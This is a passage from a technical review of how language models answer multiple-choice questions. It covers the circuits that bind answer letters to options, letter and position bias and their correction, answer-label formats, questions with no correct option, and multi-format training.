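Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers. Each contains 64 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's internal state separately. Lieberum and colleagues used activation patching to find which of these components matter for the answer. They ran the model on two questions with different answers, copied a component's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first question's answer. On six MMLU subjects that Chinchilla handles well, 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) accounted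 for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. Copying the outputs of all 45 at once recovered most of the accuracy.

In this account, the model connects an option to its letter mainly through two kinds of attention heads. "Content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the option's label, then raise the probability of that letter.

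The model has to link a label to its option indirectly because it reads from left to right. When it processes the label "B", it hasn't yet read "bladder", so its internal state at that token can't record what B stands for, but it can record that B is the second label in a list. If the model also identifies the second option's text as the right answer, it can match that text to B by position.

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the correct letter heads work by position. They compressed the part of each head that matches the answer to a label into three dimensions, which did not hurt performance on ordinary questions, and then changed the prompts. New separators between the options made no significant difference. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even before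 any patching, and the heads barely attended to the labels. The heads therefore seem to have learned a mix of a general rule about the nth item in a list and something specific to the letters A to D.

Other components were even more specialised. Some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer was, and most of the feed-forward blocks contributed strongly only when one or two particular letters were correct. Chinchilla's good score on ordinary questions therefore came from a mixture of components, only some of which generalise.

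*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to open models from the Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Its simplest task states a fact and then asks for it, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Without answer options, every model named the right colour 100% of the time, so a lack of knowledge can't explain errors on the lettered version. Most of the models also did well with the labels A to D, Q/Z/R/X and 1 to 4, regardless of the right option's position.

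In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the choice of letter depended mainly on a single attention head in layer 24. Heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then raised the chosen letter's score above the others. The feed-forward blocks raised the scores of all the answer letters by about the same amount. This division between attention heads and feed-forward blocks resembles the split between choice and form in the loss.

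When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which appeared nowhere in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only at layers 29 and 23 respectively. Olmo did not do this when the labels were 1 to 4. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that Olmo's layer 24 may represent the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position. A model that works this way could choose the right option but still output the wrong kind of label if the late switch failed.

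### When the model makes its choice

These studies looked mainly at the last token of the prompt, but the model may have settled on an option before that. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the eventual answers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B from the models' internal states. At the line break after the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer, a probe on the middle layers could already identify the option the model would choose.

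At that point the winner could be either an option's content or its letter, because the two coincide in ordinary prompts. Wong and colleagues separated them by reassigning the letters while keeping the contents in order. The early probes still found the position of the winning content but could no longer predict the letter. Late-layer probes at the tokens just before the answer predicted the letter but not the content's position. The models therefore seem to choose the content first and attach its letter later. Probes show only that the information is present, but patching along their directions also supported this order.

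In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the representation of the labels mostly followed their order in the list, but in Qwen3-8B it changed substantially when the letters moved, so position and alphabet seem harder to separate there. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend to the contents of the options instead of their labels, much like Chinchilla's content gatherers. The evidence favours a lookup by position in models of several families, but there is little evidence on how a model judges the options' contents.

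### Preferring a letter whatever it stands for

A model can connect letters to their options correctly and still favour one letter. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, nearly all from the LLaMA, Vicuna and Falcon families, and moved the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Falcon-40B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. GPT-3.5-turbo's scores varied less, from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

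Models differ in which letter or position they favour. Models of different sizes trained on the same data had different preferences, which is evidence against explaining the preferences simply by letter frequencies in that data. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and LLaMA models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. With five options, GPT-3.5-turbo's preference shifted to the fourth or the last. These models are all old, so the direction of their bias is weak evidence about current models.

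Such results could come from a preference for the token "A" (token bias) or for whichever option comes first (position bias). Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two with GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU. They measured bias by the spread of recall, meaning how much the share of correct answers varies with the letter of the right option. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label any position, only reduced the spread from 5.5 to 5.1 points. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the option reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that token bias is the main cause and that position bias is less regular.

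In the second comparison, the improvement could come from removing a preference for certain tokens, but also from removing an uncertain binding step, since without letters a model has nothing to bind. Results also differ by model and task. For Llama-2-13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on MMLU. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that the bias on legal questions was mainly positional and only secondarily tied to the label.

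A single bias score can also hide what a model is doing. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) presents each question in a set of orders in which every content appears equally often at every position. If a model always chooses the same content, its answers fall evenly on all the positions and add nothing to the apparent bias. All of the bias comes from the questions on which its choice changes with the order. Let $F$ be the share of those questions, $f$ the distribution of all answers over positions, and $g$ the same distribution for the changing questions alone. Then

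$$\mathrm{std}(f) = F \cdot \mathrm{std}(g)$$

Suppose one model changes its choice on 40% of questions with a spread of 0.10, and another on 10% with a spread of 0.40. Both score 0.04, although the first changes its choice often and favors some positions only slightly, while the second rarely changes its choice but picks the same position nearly every time it does. A model's score can therefore fall simply because more of the questions are easy for it.

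### Separating the label from the content

If the preference for a label is independent of the content beside it, a tester can estimate it and divide it out. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, does this. Let $d_i$ be a label, $o$ the content shown beside it and $q$ the question. PriDe assumes

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) \times P_{\text{content}}(o \mid q)$$

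The prior is the model's preference for the label, including any preference for its position. To estimate it, the tester rotates the contents through the $n$ labels, so that each content appears once beside each label, and takes the geometric mean of each label's observed probabilities:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P_{\text{observed}}^{(k)}(d_i \mid q)\right)$$

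Here $k$ numbers the rotations. Across the full set, each label is paired with every option's content, so the contents contribute the same factor to each label and cancel out. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers.

In this hypothetical example, a model has a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and prefers "bladder" to "kidney" by 0.6 to 0.4. The tester can see only the probabilities in the first two rows.

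| Step | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is bladder, B is kidney | 0.78 | 0.22 | A, bladder |
| A is kidney, B is bladder | 0.61 | 0.39 | A, kidney |
| Geometric mean of the two rows, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | (the prior) |
| Second row divided by the prior, rescaled | 0.40 | 0.60 | B, bladder |

The model answered A both times, so it failed the reordering test even though it preferred the right content in both orders. Dividing by the prior recovers that preference.

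Rotating the options in every four-option question would take four runs per question. PriDe rotates only a small sample, averages the priors it finds there, and applies the average to all the other questions. With a 5% sample, this takes about 1.15 runs per question. Across the 20 models, PriDe reduced the bias more than full or cyclic permutation at low compute, and usually raised accuracy a little. It mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, typically to the model's second choice. Priors estimated in one subject area also worked in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the areas were very different. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled did not help, and the recall spread rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

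The product form is plausible because a component of the network that adds a fixed amount to the score of the letter A multiplies A's probability by a fixed factor before normalisation, as a prior does. Chinchilla's single-letter heads might work like this, though nobody seems to have tested it. The product form fails if the order of the options changes how the model evaluates their contents, for example if it processes the last one less thoroughly.

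PriDe also can't help a model that can't connect letters to the options they stand for. If such a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3 whichever order the options are in, PriDe estimates a prior of 0.7 and 0.3, and dividing by it leaves an even split. Chinchilla 7B had some of the relevant knowledge, but its letter probabilities probably didn't reflect it.

Training can reduce a letter preference more directly. If each training question appears once in every rotation of its options, the right answer is equally often A, B, C and D. A model that ignores the contents of the options then has an average loss of at least ln 4 on the choice of letter, whichever letters it prefers, and can get below that only by using the contents. Rotation still can't remove a habit such as picking the longest option. To look for clues of this kind, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested models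 on the options without the question and placed the right one in each of the four positions in turn. If a model's choice did not depend on the contents, its four accuracies would sum to one, so a higher sum shows that the wording of the options contains a clue.

### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

One edit to the bladder example in the first section replaced the letters with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested this edit on 20 instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and OLMo 2 families. They used MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options. The prompt told the model to pick the correct option and respond with only the letter, only the number or only the Roman numeral. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label exactly.

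| Test | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, mean accuracy | 63.06% | 42.16% | 32.62% |
| MMLU-Pro, mean accuracy | 35.50% | 22.33% | 20.17% |
| MMLU-Pro, share of permitted labels | 98.81% | 51.22% | 44.12% |
| MMLU, change without the instruction (17 models) | −1.87 points | −5.71 points | −10.84 points |
| MMLU, accuracy without option contents (17 models) | 23.34% | 13.90% | 12.97% |
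| MMLU-Pro, change with three worked examples | −0.21 points | +3.14 points | +3.32 points |

The means don't describe a typical model. On MMLU, eight of the 20 models varied by no more than 8 points across the three formats, including the four largest Qwen models and OLMo 2 32B (71.12% to 72.28%). Eleven varied by more than 25 points. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80.60% with numbers, 47.48% with letters and 8.40% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama models on only about 700 MMLU questions, but the margin of error for a sample of that size is a few points, which is too small to explain a 72-point gap.

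Lim and Lim conclude that instruction-tuned models can't reliably execute even the simplest instructions. Their data show that many of these models fail to give the label they were asked for, but not that the models fail to connect labels to options. For the five models that gave permitted letters on at least 90% of MMLU-Pro questions, the kind of label made little difference. Each model's accuracy with letters was within 4 points of its accuracy with numbers, sometimes above it and sometimes below.

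Exact matching can explain some of the gap, because it counts "B." and "B. Bladder" as wrong. Phi-3 medium scored 63.56% on MMLU with numbers but 0.00% with letters. Random letters would have scored about 25%, so the model must almost never have given a bare letter. On MMLU-Pro, it almost never gave a number in place of a letter either.

For most of the other models, punctuation isn't the main problem. When prompts asked for a letter, Lim and Lim found that about 51% of replies were permitted letters, 27% were numerals and 22% were something else, averaged over the 20 models on MMLU-Pro. The two Phi-3 models account for nearly half of that last group. A more lenient scorer that accepted "B." would have recovered at most the 22%, while the numerals are a real violation of the instruction. However, a model that answers "2" to mean the second option may have found the right position and failed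 only to convert it into a letter. The late switch in Olmo suggests this might happen. Lim and Lim don't report how often the numerals matched the right option.

Letters score much higher under other scoring methods. When Zheng and colleagues checked only the first token of each answer, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 67.2% on MMLU with letters and 65.8% with numbers. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the probabilities of the permitted letters and found a mean of 63.6% on MMLU over 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. That is close to Lim and Lim's mean for numbers and more than 20 points above their mean for letters. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ, but it suggests that Lim and Lim's letter scores were low mostly because of the form of the replies.

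Lim and Lim also quantised all the models to 4 bits, storing the weights at low precision to save memory. This applied equally to all three formats, so it could cause the gap only if it harmed performance with letters and Roman numerals more than with numbers. Ruling that out would require a run at full precision.

### The tests with parts of the prompt removed

Removing the instruction lowered accuracy, and Lim and Lim take this as evidence that instructions help but don't remove the bias. But the edit also removes the request to respond with only the label. "B. Bladder" is then an acceptable answer, yet exact matching still marks it wrong. OLMo 2 32B lost 36 points with letters and Qwen2.5 7B lost 32.5. These large losses are evidence that both models had been following the instruction when it was in the prompt.

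In the test without option contents, the model saw a question followed by only "A. B. C. D." No content distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one, so a model that always gives a permitted letter scores about 25%, and a lower score mainly reflects replies outside the permitted set. The low scores with letters probably reflect the same format problem as before, and little principled refusal. Declining to choose might well be the most sensible response to empty options, but models that declined for that reason should do so equally with every kind of label. With numbers, the mean score was 23.34%, close to chance. Most of these models picked a number for an empty option but were much less likely to give a letter.

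Three worked examples did not significantly improve mean accuracy in any format, but their effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B gave permitted letters on 15% of MMLU-Pro questions without examples and 79% with them. With Roman numerals, Llama 3.1 70B's share of permitted answers rose from 11% to 83%, and its accuracy rose by 35 points. Other models, such as Phi-3 and the smallest Qwen, hardly changed or got worse. The paper lists Llama 3.3 70B at 53.09% accuracy for Roman numerals without examples, which must be wrong because only 16.50% of its replies were permitted Roman numerals. If its true accuracy was at most about 16%, the examples improved this model considerably, rather than making it 10 points worse as the paper reports.

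### Whether the preference for numbers comes from pretraining

Lim and Lim offer two explanations for the gap. In discussing the main results, they attribute it to formatting priors from instruction tuning, which would have taught models to favour numerical outputs. Elsewhere they call it an artefact of pretraining that tuning fails to overwrite. Both could be partly true, but base models should already have the preference only if it comes from pretraining.

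The comparison covers five pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU-Pro. Subtracting the reported changes from the tuned models' scores gives the scores of the base models without examples:

| Model | Stage | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Base | 47.80% | 38.59% | 14.45% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Tuned | 48.76% | 52.52% | 44.79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 31.24% | 3.76% | 0.77% |
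| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned | 39.37% | 8.37% | 2.79% |

Both base models already did much better with numbers, which suggests that the gap originates in pretraining. Tuning then removed most of the gap in Qwen2.5 14B and slightly widened it in Llama 3.1 8B. Across the five pairs, each tested with and without examples, the gap between formats narrowed in five of ten cases, so "fails to overwrite" is too strong as a general claim. The evidence for pretraining isn't conclusive, because exact matching especially penalises base models, which haven't been trained to stop after a bare label.

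A model can learn to bind letters to options during pretraining, well before instruction tuning. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested successive versions of the Olmo 7B base model on their colour task, with three examples in each prompt. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while the model still did poorly on harder datasets. Later training widened the margin between the right letter and the others.

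How well tuning teaches a model to reply with the requested kind of label depends on the developer's choices. Across three versions of Mistral 7B, all the same size, the MMLU score rose from 25.65% to 43.03% and then 56.63% with letters, and from 8.44% to 45.38% with Roman numerals, but by only 9 points with numbers. Lim and Lim did not test proprietary systems, so their results don't show whether the frontier models of 2026 still have this problem.

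## What happens when none of the options is correct

On an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model that picks the best option listed gives the same answer as a model that picks an option only if it is true. If a tester deletes the true option, the first model still picks a letter, while the second must decline or give an answer that isn't listed. Deleting the true option is a direct sensitivity test because every remaining letter is wrong, regardless of which letter the model tends to prefer.

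Ordinary training data can't teach a model to decline when every option is wrong. Let $s_k$ be the plausibility that a model assigns to option $k$. The model could always choose the option with the highest $s_k$, or it could choose that option only if its plausibility exceeds some threshold $\tau$ and otherwise decline. If every training question has a true option, both rules can fit the data. But declining is never the target response, so a model with a threshold is penalized whenever all the options for a hard question fall below $\tau$. Training therefore doesn't encourage a model to develop a threshold, and may cause it to lose one it already has.

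### Penalising invalid choices

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. Some questions still had a defensible answer after the deletion. For example, the options for a question about the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots included both 1:04, the official answer, and 15:60. Kim and Jung had ChatGPT and Gemini screen the questions, reviewed the results themselves, and dropped 47 questions with errors in the answer key and 72 with another defensible option. These 119 questions accounted for about 40% of GPT-5's apparent failures, so studies with lighter filtering probably overstate how often models fail.

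On the remaining 1,118 questions, the model could choose one of the nine options left or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In the main runs it also told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct, and asked it to write out its reasoning first. The invalid forced-choice rate (IFR) leaves out incomplete and unreadable responses:

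$$\mathrm{IFR} = \frac{\text{responses that choose an option}}{\text{responses that choose an option or abstain}}$$

A model may choose a wrong option because it can't solve the problem. Kim and Jung therefore computed a second rate, the CIFR, on only the questions that the model had answered correctly in all three runs when the correct option was present. The last column of the table gives the CIFR when the prompt stated the scoring rule but not that the list might lack a correct answer.

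| Model | Accuracy, correct option present | IFR | CIFR | CIFR, scoring rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% | 21.7% |
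| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% | not tested |

Every model chose invalid options on some problems that it could reliably solve. Claude Sonnet 5 did so almost twice as often as GPT-5, although their ordinary accuracy differed by less than 2 points. Qwen3-8B's low rate probably understates how often it makes this error, because only 77% of its responses to the altered questions were usable.

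Stating that there might be no correct choice lowered the CIFR in all six models that Kim and Jung tested with and without the statement, but never to zero. A vaguer instruction to abstain when unsure lowered it much less overall, and GPT-4.1-mini's rate was higher with that instruction (48.2%) than with the scoring rule alone. That makes some sense, since a model that has just solved the problem should not be unsure of the answer.

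The size of the penalty hardly mattered. Kim and Jung tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, and no model's CIFR varied by more than 1.5 points. With 4 points for a correct answer and a penalty of $c$, choosing an option has a positive expected score if its probability of being correct exceeds $c/(4+c)$, which is 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties. Either the models' confidence rarely fell between these thresholds or the models didn't use the penalty to decide whether to answer. Every prompt also included the explicit instruction to abstain, so the penalty may have had little additional effect.

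Both models chose invalid options much more often on 340 MMLU questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini in 46.5% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 40.3%. On the questions they had reliably answered correctly, the rates were still 42.2% and 32.7%. The comparison with mathematics is loose, because an option in law or history can be partly right. The scoring rule also works differently here. A model that assumes one of the three remaining options is correct can expect to gain 0.67 points by guessing at random, whereas with nine options it can expect to lose 0.44. The prompt warned against this assumption, but the penalty did not reinforce the warning.

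### "None of the above" as the correct option

An older version of the test replaces the true option with "None of the above", so a model can still answer correctly by choosing a letter. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models this way on the MMLU questions they judged suitable. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on the altered questions, at 65.7%, down from 90.8%. When "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong options instead, average accuracy was 67.4%.

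The fall was more than three times as large in business ethics as in mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a mathematics problem and then look for its answer among the options, while an ethics question makes it compare the options with one another. Errors in selecting the questions may also contribute, since GPT-4o chose which ones were suitable and agreed with human reviewers only 72.4% of the time on a sample of 200.

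Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made "None of the other answers" the correct option and found similar losses on MMLU. Accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for o3-mini, from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 66% to 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers interpret these losses as a sign that models rely on memory more than reasoning. But guessing would give about 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been systematically avoiding the right option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest this may be because exam writers often include such an option but seldom make it the correct one. A model could have learned this pattern from its training text and could apply it even when it can tell that the other options are wrong. The option's wording also matters. In Tam and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini scored 37.6% with "Answer not found" and 47.6% with "None of the above".

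Training a model to choose "None of the above" more often doesn't necessarily teach it when that option is correct. Tam and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions that included "None of the above" as either a right or a wrong option, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of good and bad responses. The resulting model was more accurate than a version tuned only on ordinary questions when "none" was right (57.7% against 28.5%), but less accurate when it was wrong (54.7% against 64.1%).

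If DPO had only made the model choose "none" more often, by the same amount whether or not "none" was right, a rough calculation shows that accuracy would have fallen to about 38% on the questions where "none" was wrong. Actual accuracy was higher, so the model did learn something about when to use the option. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 38.9% when "none" was right and fell from 39.0% to 30.0% when it was wrong. The same calculation predicts a fall to 29%, so the gain on these harder questions seems to come almost entirely from choosing "none" more often regardless of whether it was right.

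### Choosing the least incorrect option

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose that a model picks the option it treats as most correct without rejecting the others. This is the rule without a threshold. They tested seven models on questions that each model had answered correctly in every order of the options, then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. On MMLU, LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the correct options but rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95.1% and rejected 73.0%. LLaMA 3 70B could therefore reliably pick the right option from a list but accept most of the wrong ones when it saw them alone. However, a general tendency to say yes would have a similar effect, and that tendency might not operate when the model sees all the options together.

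Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that models were 84% to 99% as confident in the most tempting wrong option as in the correct one, but they included only wrong options that the model had already accepted. They also asked models to select every correct option in questions the models had originally got wrong. The selections included the correct option at least 79% of the time, but a model that selected every option would have scored 100%.

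If models only compare options, their accuracy should fall when the wrong options become more tempting. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested this by pooling the 20 options from five questions about the same long passage and asking the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, so they call any lost accuracy the "elimination credit" that the original format had given. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 70.4% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The longer list didn't cause the drop, because every text model did at least as well as on the original questions when the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers to questions about other passages.

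The elimination credit measures how much a score depended on weak wrong options, but not whether a model has a threshold for rejecting every option. A model that ranks all 20 options perfectly loses nothing, even if it would choose the next-best option once the correct one was deleted. Eltahir and colleagues tested this separately by deleting two of the five answers from each pool and allowing "none" as a reply. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the questions that still had answers, at 75.0% and 75.3%. When the correct answer had been deleted, Gemini 3.6 Flash still chose an option for 27.8% of the questions, and Flash-Lite for 69.8%. Seven of the eight open-weight models did so for 87% or more. Ranking the options and rejecting all of them seem to be separate skills, at least in models that answer directly, like these.

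Whether a model rejects the list also depends on how bad the options are. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. When the correct answer was removed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" for only 3.8% of dog pictures. When the wrong options came from unrelated domains, both Qwen and InternVL2.5-8B chose that option every time. The models could reject a list, but their threshold for accepting an option was too low to exclude a plausible wrong breed.

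Models also may not always choose the least incorrect option. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple addition problems with two wrong sums as the options. The models they analysed chose the sum nearer to the correct one only about 53% of the time, which is close to chance, though models may not judge plausibility by numerical distance.

### Whether a forced choice is obedience

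A model that returns a letter when no option is correct, as in the bladder question with its correct option removed, may be obeying a prompt that demands a letter. This objection is strongest against experiments like that of Góral and colleagues, whose standard prompt asked the model to respond only with A or B. They counted a response as a success if it gave the true answer or pointed out that no option was right.

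In the arithmetic test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.1% of the time under the standard prompt and 99% of the time with an added warning that the answer might not be among the options. Its failures under the standard prompt therefore look like compliance with the instructions. GPT-4o succeeded less than 1% of the time with or without the warning, although it got every sum right when the correct answer was listed. Whether GPT-4o was also complying remains unclear, because the prompt with the warning still included the order to reply only with A or B.

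When the prompt no longer demanded a bare letter, success rose from 9% to 84% in one set of runs with no other guidance. It rose from 0% to 95% when the prompt still told the model to choose exactly one option, which obedience alone does not easily explain. Demanding a bare letter may also do harm by leaving the model no room to work out the sum and compare it with the listed options.

Góral and colleagues also replaced the wrong sums with random nouns. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always chose one, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B never did. A random noun is not a plausible sum, so obedience explains these choices better than a search for the least incorrect option. In some contexts, GPT-4o could reject the options instead of giving a letter. When every option was wrong or unsafe, as in questions about household chemicals, it did so 88% of the time under the standard prompt and 68%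 of the time when told to choose one.

Obedience is a much weaker explanation for failures under Kim and Jung's main prompt. The prompt specified when to abstain and which word to use, and it set a penalty for wrong choices, so a model that chose an invalid option was disobeying. Obedience might explain part of the extra failures under weaker instructions, but not the 9% to 46% that remained on problems the six main models could solve.

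Models are also more likely to reject all the wrong options when "none of these" is a lettered option than when the instructions merely permit "none" as an answer. Eltahir and colleagues compared these two prompts on the same questions with the correct answers deleted. The figures are the share of these questions for which each model still chose one of the wrong options.

| Model | "None" permitted in the instructions | "None of these" listed as an option |
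|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 45.7% |

Qwen3-8B needed the same knowledge in both cases, but it declined about half of the questions when it could do so with a letter and almost none when it had to write a word. Some models seem to have learned to answer with a listed letter so strongly that they rarely use a permitted alternative. However, compared with the pooled version, the listed option also made ten of the eleven text models more likely to decline questions that did have an answer, so part of the improvement may again be a habit of choosing "none".

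### Base models and tuned models

If instruction tuning teaches models to always pick a letter, base models should do better on questions without a correct option. In Góral and colleagues' arithmetic test, they often did. Under the standard prompt, Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded 99% of the time as a base model and 16% after tuning, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 80% to 39%. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning, then reached 100% after further training with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

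But a base model could also pass this test by ignoring the format. The scorer accepted either the letter or the number in ordinary questions, and accepted the true sum when neither option was right. A model that simply wrote "122" after "59 + 63" would therefore get full marks on both, which isn't evidence that it checked the options and rejected them. On MMLU, where a model can't succeed just by adding two numbers, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B no longer did better than the tuned one. The results are good evidence that tuning can make a model choose a letter when no option is correct, but much weaker evidence that it removes an ability to judge options.

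### Noticing the defect and answering anyway

An incorrect choice doesn't show whether the model missed the defect in the question or identified it and chose an option anyway, but the model's written reasoning sometimes does. In one of Kim and Jung's examples, GPT-5-mini correctly calculated that an infinite series sums to about 1.582, wrote that the closest choice was 1.618, and chose it. In another, it found that the answer was 3 and stated that 3 was not among the choices. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6, concluded that 6 must be the intended answer, and chose it. The prompt had told the model what to do if no choice was correct, though guessing the intended answer might be sensible on a real exam with a misprint.

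Other cases are harder to classify. When Góral and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku to add 59 and 63 step by step, it reached 122 and then answered "B. 123". The model had produced the information it needed to reject that option, but it never explicitly compared the two numbers.

Kim and Jung chose their examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples can't show how common it is. Measuring that would require counting how many of the invalid choices follow a statement that no option fits. The effect of written reasoning gives a partial indication. Removing it raised the invalid forced-choice rate on the mathematics questions from 16.2% to 81.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 31.0% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The models' ordinary accuracy also fell by about half, so many of the extra failures were presumably on problems they couldn't solve without working them out.

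A model that fails to notice that no option is correct may need room to reason, while one that notices and answers anyway needs a clearer rule about what to do next. In the second case, a user who reads the reasoning can still find the problem. GPT-5-mini's reasoning included a warning that the correct value was missing, but a program that read only the final letter would have discarded it.

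## Training in one answer format, in several formats and in several wordings

When the correct answer was missing from a list, Qwen3-8B declined far more often if it could do so with a letter than if it had to write a word. The answer format can evidently determine whether a model uses what it has learned, and training on a single format may be part of the reason. A developer can train the model on several answer formats, or on several wordings of the same instruction. Both should make its answers more consistent, but a model could also become consistent by learning each format and wording separately.

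In 2023, Liang and colleagues tried to make all the formats uniform by rewriting unfamiliar instructions in the training layout. With this method, somebody has to convert each new kind of prompt, and the model still depends on the layout as much as before. More recent studies try to reduce that dependence.

### One question in four formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six English and Chinese benchmarks. Four language models judged whether each question would still have a single, gradable answer without its options, and 30,669 questions were approved by at least three. One of the four models then rewrote each of these questions as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and an open question, with three paraphrases of each. Two other models reviewed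 every rewrite, and the fourth settled disagreements.

This left 11,842 questions and 142,104 prompts. The bladder question, for example, might become "The liver stores urine. Is this statement correct?", "The organ that stores urine is the ____" and "Which organ stores urine?" False statements used the wrong answer options. All versions of a question went into the same set, either training (9,476 questions) or test (2,366), so no model was trained on a test question in another format.

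A model solves a question in a given format if it answers at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. Pass@4 is the share of questions it solves in at least one format, and pass^4 is the share it solves in all four. Their ratio is cross-format robustness:

$$\text{cross-format robustness} = \frac{\text{pass}^4}{\text{pass@4}}$$

Dividing by pass@4 is meant to exclude questions the model can't answer, but it doesn't exclude all of them. A model that guesses "true" or "false" at random gets at least two of three paraphrases right half the time, so its pass@4 would be at least 50% by chance. Pass@4 therefore overstates how many questions a model can answer without guessing, which makes the ratio too low as a measure of how consistently it answers them.

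### Five training conditions

Liu and colleagues compared an untuned GLM4-9B with four versions fine-tuned for one epoch. Full-format training used every question in all four formats. The two FormatMix conditions used only 30% of the questions in all four formats and kept the rest as multiple choice. In one condition, the researchers chose the 30% at random. In the other ("targeted"), they chose the questions on which the untuned model's accuracy varied most between formats. A question that the model always got right as multiple choice and true/false but never in the other two formats would be among the first chosen.

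Expanding questions into more formats also increases the amount of training. If a share $\rho$ of the questions appears in all four formats, the training set is $1 + 3\rho$ times as large as one with multiple choice alone. This is 1.9 times as large for FormatMix and 4 times for full-format training. The last condition controlled for this by repeating multiple-choice prompts until there were as many prompts as in FormatMix.

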